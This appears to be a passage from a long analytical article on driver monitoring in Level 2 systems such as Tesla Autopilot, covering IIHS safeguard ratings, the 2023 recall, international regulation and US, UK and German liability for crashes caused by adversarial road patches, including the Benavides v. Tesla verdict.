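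Between the first and fourth weeks, first reminders per 1,000 miles rose by 26% while escalations fell by 64%. Over the same period, drivers increasingly looked away, did other things and took both hands off the wheel during the reminders and in the 10 seconds before and after them. They also let go again sooner after each reminder ended. Escalations alone would therefore give a misleading picture of how the drivers' behavior changed.

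The drivers seem to have learned how long they could wait before nudging the wheel. IIHS says the effect on safety is hard to measure, because shorter lapses are less dangerous but the drivers had more of them. I suspect the false alarms made matters worse. If half the reminders reach people already holding the wheel, drivers learn to respond by nudging it rather than by looking at the road.

Reminders also directly affect only a small part of the drive. At 60 mph, a reminder every 3 miles comes once every 3 minutes. Even if each one secured 10 seconds of full attention, that would cover only about 6% of the drive. To do more, reminders have to change how drivers behave the rest of the time.

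The Volvo trial offers a rough test of stronger warnings. Before the last group of drivers took part, Volvo added a picture of hands on a wheel, a colour change from amber to red and increasingly urgent tones. Reagan and colleagues found this group distracted about a third of the time. Its training and mileage also differed, so the trial can't isolate the effect of the warnings, but they clearly didn't stop drivers from becoming distracted.

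### Inconsistent alerts in three Teslas

A reminder can shape a driver's behavior only if it comes reliably. In *Evaluating the Reliability of Tesla Model 3 Driver Assist Functions*, Bauchwitz and Cummings (2020) tested this with three 2018 cars at Duke University. The US Department of Transportation partly funded the work.

Tesla's documentation implied that a car travelling at 70 mph on a highway would alert the driver after about 25 seconds without hands on the wheel. The cars took just over 30 seconds on average, although one gave an alert after 11. One car also weaved within its lane and repeatedly hit the rumble strip.

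The cars varied far more in how quickly they detected that the road had become too difficult for them. On a test track, the painted lane lines ended shortly before two sharp bends, and the driver ignored all alerts. At 35 mph, the first alert came 13 to 383 metres after the start of the bends. In 10 of the 30 runs, the car drove for about 24 seconds past the start of the bends before giving an alert. After the first alert, the timing barely varied between runs, with the second alert coming 10 seconds later and the third 5 seconds after that. All 30 runs ended in a safe stop.

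In another test, a painted line directed traffic out of a lane blocked by cones. The cars gave no alert in 14 of 30 runs. One car never steered around the cones in its ten runs and alerted the driver in only three of them.

The three cars had different software versions, and one had a newer computer, so the study can't separate differences between cars from differences between updates. Autopilot has also changed since the study. Still, the results show that a precise alert timer is of little use if the car doesn't detect a problem. A road patch is an even harder case because it shows the camera convincing lane lines instead of none.

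### The IIHS safeguard ratings

IIHS rates one system acceptable, two marginal and 11 poor in its *partial automation safeguards* table. The last column below shows whether a system lets the driver steer within the lane without switching lane centering off.

| System | Overall | Driver monitoring | Attention reminders | Shared steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexus Teammate | Acceptable | Marginal | Good | Good |
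| GM Super Cruise | Marginal | Poor | Good | Poor |
| Nissan ProPILOT Assist with Navi-link | Marginal | Marginal | Acceptable | Good |
| BMW Active Driving Assistant Pro | Poor | Marginal | Poor | Good |
| Ford BlueCruise | Poor | Acceptable | Good | Good |
| Ford hands-on lane centering | Poor | Acceptable | Good | Good |
| Genesis Highway Driving Assist 2 | Poor | Poor | Poor | Good |
| Genesis Lane Following Assist | Poor | Poor | Poor | Good |
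| Lexus Lane Tracing Assist | Poor | Poor | Poor | Good |
| Mercedes-Benz Active Steering Assist | Poor | Marginal | Poor | Good |
| Nissan ProPILOT Assist 2.0 | Poor | Poor | Acceptable | Good |
| Tesla Autopilot | Poor | Poor | Poor | Poor |
| Tesla Full Self-Driving (Beta) | Poor | Poor | Acceptable | Poor |
| Volvo Pilot Assist | Poor | Poor | Poor | Good |

The overall rating doesn't reliably show how well a car monitors its driver. BlueCruise has better monitoring than Lexus Teammate and equally good reminders, but its overall rating is poor, partly because it scored poorly on safety features such as seat-belt checks. For a steering attack, I would look at the last three columns first.

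These were still the latest ratings in January 2026, and no headline IIHS (2026) has published since May announces new ones. They cover specific models, none newer than 2024, and the Tesla software tested predates the December 2023 recall. The ratings measure how the car responds when a test driver deliberately misbehaves, not whether ordinary drivers become more attentive as a result.

### Testing the driver's performance

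The alternative is to measure how drivers respond when the system fails. Wiggerich, of Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute, proposed such a test at a vehicle-safety conference in 2023. His track experiment, in which three of 20 Autopilot drivers hit a stationary target, was a trial of the method. A system passes only if it meets three criteria:

- All 20 drivers avoid the target.
- Their minimum times to collision average more than 1 second.
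- An observer rates none of their reactions as dangerous.

Under the industry guidance behind the test, success by all 20 is enough to conclude that at least 85% of drivers could control the situation. Autopilot failed the first and third criteria. It failed the third because the observer rated 20% of reactions as dangerous.

All the drivers had their hands on the wheel and their eyes on the road, so a monitoring system would have had nothing to report. People driving manually often slowed down when the target first came into view, 5 to 10 seconds before they would have reached it. Most Autopilot drivers waited for the car to respond to the target or warn them. Wiggerich suggests that drivers may have been reluctant to brake early because braking switches Autopilot off.

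With so few drivers, the difference between three collisions and none was not statistically significant, although the difference in time to collision was. The participants also used Autopilot for only half an hour, whereas habits changed over weeks in the IIHS studies. But any design that works can pass a performance test, including one that limits the steering instead of watching the driver more closely. A version for lane centering could replace the stationary target with a steering error that comes without a warning, and would come closer to testing the safeguard that manufacturers claim.

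### The 2023 Autopilot recall as a test

Recall 23V-838 tried to fix weak driver engagement with software. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) lists its five parts:

- **Activation:** an optional setting starts Autopilot with one pull of the stalk. With it on, accidentally overriding the steering cancels cruise control as well as Autosteer, so the car slows noticeably.
- **Off-highway use:** Autopilot demands more attention near traffic lights and stop signs.
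- **First moments:** it monitors drivers more closely just after they switch it on.
- **Suspension:** drivers lose Autopilot for a week after three or five forced shutdowns, depending on whether a cabin camera is available.
- **Visibility:** in the Model 3 and Model Y, the alert text is larger and higher on the screen.

None of these changes helps a car recognise a false lane. At most, they could make drivers readier for one.

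NHTSA opened a follow-up investigation on 25 April 2024, the day it closed the original one. It had already identified 20 crashes in cars with the new software: nine frontal collisions (45%), six road departures in low traction (30%) and five crashes after the driver had accidentally overridden the steering (25%). The mix was almost exactly the same in the 467 crashes before the recall. A sample of 20 is too small to rule out a change in the mix, and the mix does not measure the crash rate. But there is no sign in these figures that the recall had dealt with any one type of crash, including the accidental overrides that the new activation setting was meant to address.

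That setting was off by default in recalled cars, and NHTSA's testers could change it while driving. With the cabin camera covered, they found no difference in when the warnings began before and after the update. In *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024), NHTSA also asks why Tesla left related software updates out of the recall, including one meant to reduce crashes caused by hydroplaning.

NHTSA asked Tesla for weekly mileage with and without the new software, counts of hands-on-wheel warnings, and any prediction of how many crashes each change would prevent. Researchers could use the mileage and crash reports to check whether the crash rate had fallen. But the agency's *Notice of Confidential Response to Information Request sent to Tesla* (2024) records that Tesla requested confidentiality for its entire first response, so there is no public version.

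Tesla had updated 2,007,492 of 2,031,220 cars (98.8%) by the end of 2025, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). But as of October 2026, NHTSA does not appear to have published a conclusion on whether the update works.

Phil Koopman, who studies automated-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, says in Transport Topics' *NHTSA Seeks Information From Tesla on Autopilot Fix* that the agency's letter shows the recall did little to solve Autopilot's problems. He may be right, but the public evidence supports only the weaker claim that nobody outside Tesla and NHTSA can tell whether the recall made drivers more attentive.

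### What the rules require

The older UN Regulation 79 gives drivers using hands-on lane-keeping systems up to 15 seconds without holding the wheel before a visual warning, and up to 30 seconds before an audible one. UN Regulation 171, in force since September 2024, requires Level 2 systems to monitor where drivers look as well as whether they hold the wheel, and to escalate the warnings if drivers remain disengaged. The hands-free amendment proposed in April 2026 would leave gaze monitoring as the main check on driver engagement on highway-like roads at up to 130 km/h.

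In September 2025, China's industry ministry published a draft mandatory standard for "combined driver assistance", the Chinese term for Level 2 systems, planned to take effect in 2027. The draft calls for monitoring both the driver's hands and gaze.

The US has relied on investigations and recalls. Bauchwitz and Cummings noted in 2020 that no US regulation specified how driver monitoring should work or how well it should perform. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) states the principle that a Level 2 system's engagement checks should suit its design and what drivers expect of it. But NHTSA stated this when closing a defect case, and it set no alert time that a manufacturer could design to. Insurance Journal (2022) reported that NHTSA had to ask Tesla that year for the evidence behind the hands-off time Tesla allowed.

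The case-by-case approach continues. Associated Press' *Tesla faces wider probe of self-driving feature as it prepares to* (2026) reports that NHTSA's investigation of Full Self-Driving in poor visibility covers nine crashes, and that Tesla told the agency newer software would have prevented three. In September 2026, a House Democrat urged the agency to act on misuse of both Tesla systems, according to Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026).

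### Should regulators allow hands-free driving?

The evidence on keeping hands on the wheel conflicts less than it seems to, because the drivers faced different problems. Holding the wheel didn't help the Gothenburg drivers avoid an object ahead, but it helped the Jeep drivers correct a steering error, which is the kind of failure that a perception attack on lane centering causes.

A delayed response does the most harm at high speed. At 130 km/h, a driver has 1.0 second to respond to the false curve described earlier if the car is to stay within 2.5 metres. Based on the response times given earlier, about 39% of drivers watching the road would manage that. If having both hands off the wheel added the 0.44 seconds that Paula's drivers needed to start steering, only about 6% would.

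That is probably too pessimistic for a car with good gaze monitoring. The German carmakers' report found no such delay, and some drivers rest their hands close to the wheel. A driver who watches the road with free hands is also safer than one who holds the wheel while reading messages. Hands-free systems tend to have better cameras, and the only system that IIHS rates acceptable is hands-free.

Even when a camera keeps drivers' eyes on the road, they still need time to reach the wheel. A tighter limit on steering could make up for this delay. At 130 km/h, cutting the maximum sideways acceleration from 2.6 to about 1.6 m/s² would restore the lost 0.44 seconds, although the car would then have to slow down for bends with a radius below about 800 metres. I think regulators should ask for such a limit, or evidence from surprised drivers that it isn't needed, before they drop the hands-on requirement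 at motorway speeds.

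## Who is liable when the driver does not take over

Failing to take over does not by itself make a driver liable for a crash. An injured person who sues the driver must usually prove both that the driver was careless and that more care would have prevented the harm. When a road patch causes a car to leave its lane in under a second, it can be hard to prove that more care would have helped, even if the driver was plainly careless.

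In the earlier example at 108 km/h, a patch makes the lane-centering system follow a false curve, and the car touches the real lane line after 0.9 seconds. Suppose the car then injures someone in another vehicle, who sues both the driver and the carmaker. In one version the driver was watching the road, and in the other was looking at a phone. Most US states would approach the case roughly as follows, although details vary.

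### The driver's negligence

A driver is negligent if they take less care than a reasonable person would, and a reasonable person has ordinary reflexes. On the earlier estimates, only about 15% of drivers watching the road would respond in time to keep this car in its lane, so a court would have little reason to find an attentive driver negligent for reacting too late. The injured person would need to show that the driver was careless in some other way, such as by using the system on a road that the manual rules out.

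The driver with the phone was careless and may have broken a traffic law. But the injured person must still show that an attentive driver would more likely than not have avoided the crash, and that depends on the road:

- If the other vehicle was right beside the lane line, most watching drivers would have hit it too, so the phone probably made no difference.
- If there were 2.5 metres to spare, about 62% would have avoided it, so the phone probably did make a difference.

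The second result is sensitive to reaction time. If surprise delayed drivers by another half-second, the 62% would fall to about 23%, and the phone would probably not have mattered. A court would consider the particular driver and road as well as averages, but experts on both sides would argue about numbers like these.

### The carmaker's liability for a defect

Under strict product liability, the injured person does not have to prove that the carmaker was careless, only that a defect in the car caused the injury. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) describes two tests for a defective design:

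- **Consumer expectations:** the car was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when used as intended or in a reasonably foreseeable way.
- **Risk and utility:** a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and without it the car was not reasonably safe.

Neither test requires the safest possible car. An ordinary buyer probably expects lane centering to follow lines that a person can see clearly, though the carmaker would reply that its manual warns otherwise. For the second test, the injured person could propose a tighter steering limit, such as 1 m/s². A jury would have to weigh the benefit of giving many more watching drivers enough time to take over against the car's inability to follow some bends.

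Like the driver, the carmaker can dispute causation. If the driver was reading a long message, even a gentler swerve might have ended in the same crash. The claim against the car's design is therefore strongest when the driver was watching the road.

Florida courts judge a design by what was known and feasible when the car was made. Keen Lab published its sticker test in 2019, and Sato and colleagues described their patches in 2020, so the maker of a car built since then would struggle to argue that the attack was unknown. It could still argue that no effective and affordable remedy existed.

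A carmaker must also warn of dangers that are not obvious, and most drivers would not expect a patch of road to control the steering. But a warning gives a driver who is already watching the road no extra time to react. It would mainly persuade some people not to switch the system on. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of US law, says that a warning is no substitute for a safer design the maker could reasonably have adopted.

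### Misuse and shared fault

A carmaker cannot escape liability just because the driver misused the car, if the carmaker should have foreseen the misuse. Looking at a phone while the car steers is easy to foresee, given the field trials and owner surveys described earlier.

Juries in most states divide responsibility by percentage, a system called comparative fault. They might assign a large share to a driver who was using a phone and none to one who was watching the road. In most states, people who bear more than half of the fault for their own injuries recover nothing. A driver who was 60% at fault would therefore get no compensation, while a bystander could still collect from the carmaker. California would let that driver recover 40% of their damages.

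### Does the attacker's act let the carmaker off?

The person who laid the patch is liable for the harm and has probably committed a serious crime. But the police may never identify the attacker, and few attackers could pay the damages for a death or a lifelong injury. The injured person will therefore usually seek compensation from the driver and the carmaker.

The carmaker could argue that a stranger's deliberate crime is an intervening cause that breaks the link between its design and the crash. US courts tend to accept this argument when nobody could have expected the crime, but not when the crime is the danger that the defendant should have guarded against. A plaintiff could argue that the attack was foreseeable because researchers have published it repeatedly, while the carmaker could point out that there is no confirmed case of anyone using it to cause a crash on a public road.

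Florida's Supreme Court held in *Merrill Crossings v. McDonald* (1997) that defendants whose poor security had contributed to the shooting of a customer in a store's car park could not reduce their share of the damages by assigning fault to the gunman. If a court applied this reasoning to cars, a maker that had carelessly failed to fix a known weakness might have to pay the attacker's share too.

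All of this assumes that someone finds the patch. If nobody does, the driver will struggle to prove that there was an attack.

### Benavides v. Tesla

The most important US verdict on driver reliance came from a crash in Key Largo, Florida, on 25 April 2019. George McGee was using Autopilot in his Tesla Model S on a two-lane rural road. The system limited its cruise speed there to 45 mph, but McGee pressed the accelerator and reached 62 mph. He then dropped his phone, reached down for it and drove through a stop sign into a parked SUV. The SUV struck two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo.

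The car had detected the stop sign, the end of the road, a pedestrian and the SUV, but it neither braked nor sounded an alert. Autopilot switched itself off about 1.65 seconds before impact and showed a message on the display. McGee agreed that he would have had a clear view for at least 1,000 feet if he had looked up. At 62 mph, a car covers that distance in about 11 seconds.

He also accepted that driving safely was his job. But he testified that he thought of Autopilot as a "copilot" that would keep him in the lane and avoid crashes. In the three months he had owned the car, Autopilot had locked him out 23 times for inattention. He often got it back by pulling over and shifting into Park, then into Drive.

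Before trial, Tesla argued that McGee was the only legal cause of the crash. In the order quoted above, Judge Beth Bloom rejected this because an injury can have several substantial causes. She found enough evidence for a jury to conclude that Autopilot's design encouraged drivers, including McGee, to become complacent. She also found that a jury could consider it unreasonably dangerous to let drivers use Autopilot on roads Tesla had not designed it for.

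Tesla also argued that it had no duty to warn McGee because everybody knows that driving without looking is dangerous. Bloom thought the question was instead whether the danger of relying on Autopilot to avoid a collision was obvious, and a jury could doubt that it was, given Tesla's own publicity. Her distinction between accepting responsibility and knowing the system's limits also matters in an attack, because a driver can accept the duty to supervise without knowing that the car may swerve too fast to correct.

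On 1 August 2025, the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. Fortune (2025) reports that McGee had already settled with the victims, so only Tesla was on trial. The award was reported in headlines as either $329 million, the total, or $243 million, the amount Tesla owes, because Tesla pays only its own share of the compensatory damages.

| | Full award | Tesla's part |
|---|---|---|
| Compensatory damages | about $129 million | $42.6 million |
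| Punitive damages | $200 million | $200 million |
| Total | about $329 million | about $243 million |

Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) notes that most fatal Autopilot crashes have killed the drivers themselves. A driver with the same share of fault as McGee would have recovered nothing in most states.

### The appeal

In a motion after the trial, Tesla (2025) argued that no car could have prevented this crash in 2019. It also said evidence about Elon Musk, other accidents and Tesla's handling of crash data had prejudiced the jury. Judge Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, saying the evidence "more than supported" it, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026).

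Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. It argues that the driver's recklessness, not a defect, caused the collision (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). The victims' side responded in September 2026 that the jury had heard enough to conclude that McGee was misled about Autopilot's safety (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). The court does not appear to have ruled yet.

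Business groups have sided with Tesla. In its *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce says the victims faulted the car for lacking a block on using Autopilot where the crash happened, camera-based driver monitoring, and automatic braking for hazards outside the lane. The Chamber replies that these features were not standard in 2019 and that the last would have caused more false braking.

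The victims had pointed out before trial that General Motors already restricted where drivers could use Super Cruise. A feature can be available without being standard, so both sides may be right about the facts and disagree only about whether availability or standard practice should count.

The punitive damages seem more likely to be reduced or overturned than the finding of liability. Tesla wants to pay none. It also says Florida law limits them to three times the compensatory damages it owes, or about $128 million, and that the US Constitution requires an even lower figure. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) stresses that the jury mainly blamed the driver. That is a weak reason to cancel the award, because punitive damages depend on how badly the company behaved, not on whether someone else behaved worse.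 A stronger argument is that Tesla's conduct was not bad enough to punish.

### Why Tesla won earlier trials in California

Two California juries had already found for Tesla in 2023. In both cases the car had allegedly swerved, which makes them more similar to a steering attack than Benavides was.

Justine Hsu sued Tesla in Los Angeles, saying that her Model S had veered into the median of a city street with Autopilot on. The jury rejected her claims in April 2023. Jurors told Reuters afterwards that Tesla had clearly warned drivers that the car did not drive itself.

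In Riverside County, a Model 3 left a highway at about 65 mph and hit a palm tree, killing its driver, Micah Lee, and badly injuring two passengers. Their lawyers showed the jury an internal Tesla analysis from 2017 that discussed incorrect steering commands. Tesla's lawyer replied that the problems in the analysis were theoretical and that Tesla had gone on to build a safeguard against the kind of turn that caused the crash. Tesla also disputed that Autopilot was on, and Lee had been drinking. Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* says the jury had "no trouble" clearing Tesla. That seems too strong, since the jurors deliberated for days and split nine to three.

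The Florida case differed from the California cases in several ways. The victims were bystanders who had never agreed to supervise Autopilot, and nobody doubted that it was at least partly active as the car approached the junction. The plaintiffs mainly argued that Autopilot's design let drivers become inattentive, which did not depend on a malfunction. Both California trials also ended before the December 2023 Autopilot recall and before NHTSA published its criticism of Autopilot's safeguards, so those juries could not consider either.

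None of these cases involved an attack, and no court appears to have decided one that did. In an attack case, the complacency argument from Benavides would work only if an attentive driver could have avoided the crash. If the patch takes effect in 0.9 seconds, the injured person would do better to challenge the steering limits and the lack of a second check on the lane, as the California plaintiffs partly did. The injured person would still have to explain why the car swerved, and a patch found at the scene would be better evidence than either of the California plaintiffs had.

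### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that people often blame the nearest human operator when an automated system fails, even if that operator had little control over it. She calls this operator a "moral crumple zone" because they absorb the blame and protect the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Her examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the loss of Air France Flight 447.

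Her description fits the watching driver in the patch example very well. The carmaker chose how hard the car may steer and which sensors check the lane, and the driver then had less time to react than most people need. The controls allowed an override, but it would be unfair to say that this driver "could have overridden" the system in so little time.

The driver with the phone is a harder case. An obvious reply to Elish is that this driver accepted the job of supervising, received warnings, and neglected the job anyway. Drivers choose to use lane centering, and many do keep watching the road. If the law excused those who don't, they would have less reason to put their phones away, and other road users would bear the risk. Blaming McGee seems fair, since he had about 11 seconds in which to see the junction and a long record of ignoring warnings.

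Elish's supporters can answer that reliable automation itself makes people inattentive, as the Volvo trial suggested. This is a good reason to blame the carmaker as well, but it is a poor excuse for the driver, because picking up a phone is a choice, unlike mind-wandering.

A driver who accepts a Level 2 system takes on the same duty as a driving instructor, which is to supervise with reasonable care but not to guarantee the result. An instructor who reads messages during a lesson should be held responsible for a crash that an attentive instructor would have prevented. But if the learner jerked the wheel and hit a barrier within a second, too fast for even an attentive instructor to react, reading messages would be inexcusable but would not have caused the crash.

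### Can a carmaker count the driver as its defence?

UN Regulation 155 requires carmakers in participating countries to assess the cybersecurity risks of each vehicle type and take proportionate measures to protect against them. The European Union has applied it to all new cars since July 2024, but the United States does not use it.

It is unclear whether the regulation covers road patches. It defines cybersecurity as protecting vehicles from threats to their electrical or electronic components, and a patch changes what the camera sees without altering the electronics. However, the regulation's list of threats includes tampering with what a sensor measures, for example by holding a magnet near a gearbox sensor. Falsifying what a camera sees is similar, so a careful manufacturer would count it as a threat too. The regulation does not list driver takeover among its mitigations, but it does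 not forbid manufacturers from relying on it.

ISO/SAE 21434, the engineering standard that many carmakers use to meet the regulation, gives four ways to treat a risk:

- **Avoid it**, for example by not offering lane centering on some roads.
- **Reduce it**, for example with a tighter steering limit.
- **Share it**, for example through insurance or a contract with a supplier.
- **Retain it**, with recorded reasons and continued monitoring.

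A manufacturer might say that the driver reduces the risk. The driver cannot make a patch harder to lay, so they can reduce the risk only by making the harm less likely or less serious. Whether they do so is a factual question, and ISO 26262's controllability grades offer a way to test it.

If the limit is 2.5 metres, the earlier estimates for drivers who are watching the road give a grade of C1 at 45 km/h but C3, the worst grade, at 108 km/h. A manufacturer that applied the scale honestly could therefore not count the driver as a safeguard at the higher speed. Even these estimates are favourable to the manufacturer, because they assume that the driver is watching.

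Sharing the risk fits even less well. A manual can tell the owner to supervise, but the people in the next lane haven't agreed to take on any risk. If the manufacturer has no measure of its own against fast attacks, it is retaining the risk and should record that. The record could later hurt it in court, since listing the attack with "driver overrides" as the response would show that the company knew about the danger.

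### Supervised driving in UK and German law

The UK and Germany have laws that move responsibility away from the person in the driving seat, but neither law covers Level 2. Under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a car counts as self-driving only if nobody has to monitor it so as to intervene immediately. Germany's Road Traffic Act lets drivers turn their attention away from the road only if the car can recognise that they need to take over and alert them in good time, so such a car should not fail silently.

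| | Watching driver, fast patch | Driver on the phone |
|---|---|---|
| Most US states | The victim can sue the carmaker for a defect | The victim can sue both, and the jury divides the fault |
| UK | The victim can sue the carmaker for a defect | The driver's insurer also pays if attention would have prevented the crash |
| Germany | The car keeper's insurer pays without proof of fault, unless the attack counts as force majeure | The same, and the driver is liable unless they can disprove fault |

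Germany protects the victim best in the first case. The car's keeper, usually its owner, is strictly liable for harm the car does to others, so an injured pedestrian need not prove a defect in complicated software. The keeper's insurer can then try to recover the money from the carmaker. This strict liability does not cover the driver's own injuries.

A new EU Product Liability Directive will help victims in Germany and other member states. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product, and makes safety-related cybersecurity requirements relevant to whether a product is defective. It also bars a manufacturer from reducing its liability to the victim because a third party contributed to the harm, and its recitals give the example of someone exploiting a cybersecurity weakness. The manufacturer of a defective car could therefore not reduce its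 liability by blaming the person who laid the patch, but it could still ask a court to reduce an injured driver's compensation if the driver was careless.

### Proposals to move liability

Some proposals would make carmakers responsible whenever the car is steering. William Widen, a law professor, and Phil Koopman have suggested treating the software as a "computer driver" that owes other road users the same duty of care as a human, and making the manufacturer liable for its negligence. Swerving across a clear lane line would be careless for a human driver, so a victim could base a claim on the swerve itself without having to prove which alternative design would have prevented it.

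Applying this to Level 2 would solve the victim's problem in both versions of the patch example. But if the manufacturer always paid in full, drivers would have too little incentive to watch the road. A grace period after a takeover request would not settle who is liable either, because a patch does not trigger a request.

In Florida, Senator Tom Leek's SB 1616 would have limited the liability of companies that make advanced driver-assistance systems and allowed punitive damages only in certain circumstances. 凤凰网科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026), a Chinese article based on reporting by the electric-vehicle news site Electrek, reports that the bill stalled in committee in March 2026 but could return. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the Eleventh Circuit to throw out the Benavides verdict or cap the punitive damages.

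Supporters of limits on liability say that large verdicts discourage safety technology, and the Chamber of Commerce calls such verdicts an "innovation tax". An association of plaintiffs' lawyers replies that liability rewards companies for making safer products (Curley, 2026, *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*). Both groups have a financial interest. For perception attacks, the lawyers have the better argument, because only the manufacturer can change the steering limit or add a second check on the lane.

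A fairer rule would base liability on how much time the car gave its driver to respond. The manufacturer would be liable for a steering error that most attentive drivers could not correct, whatever this driver was doing. If most could have corrected it, an inattentive driver would share the liability. Courts would need to know when the error began, how sharply the car turned and how the driver responded. Since US rules do not require cars to record how their automation was operating, a manufacturer that kept no such record should have to prove that the driver had enough time.
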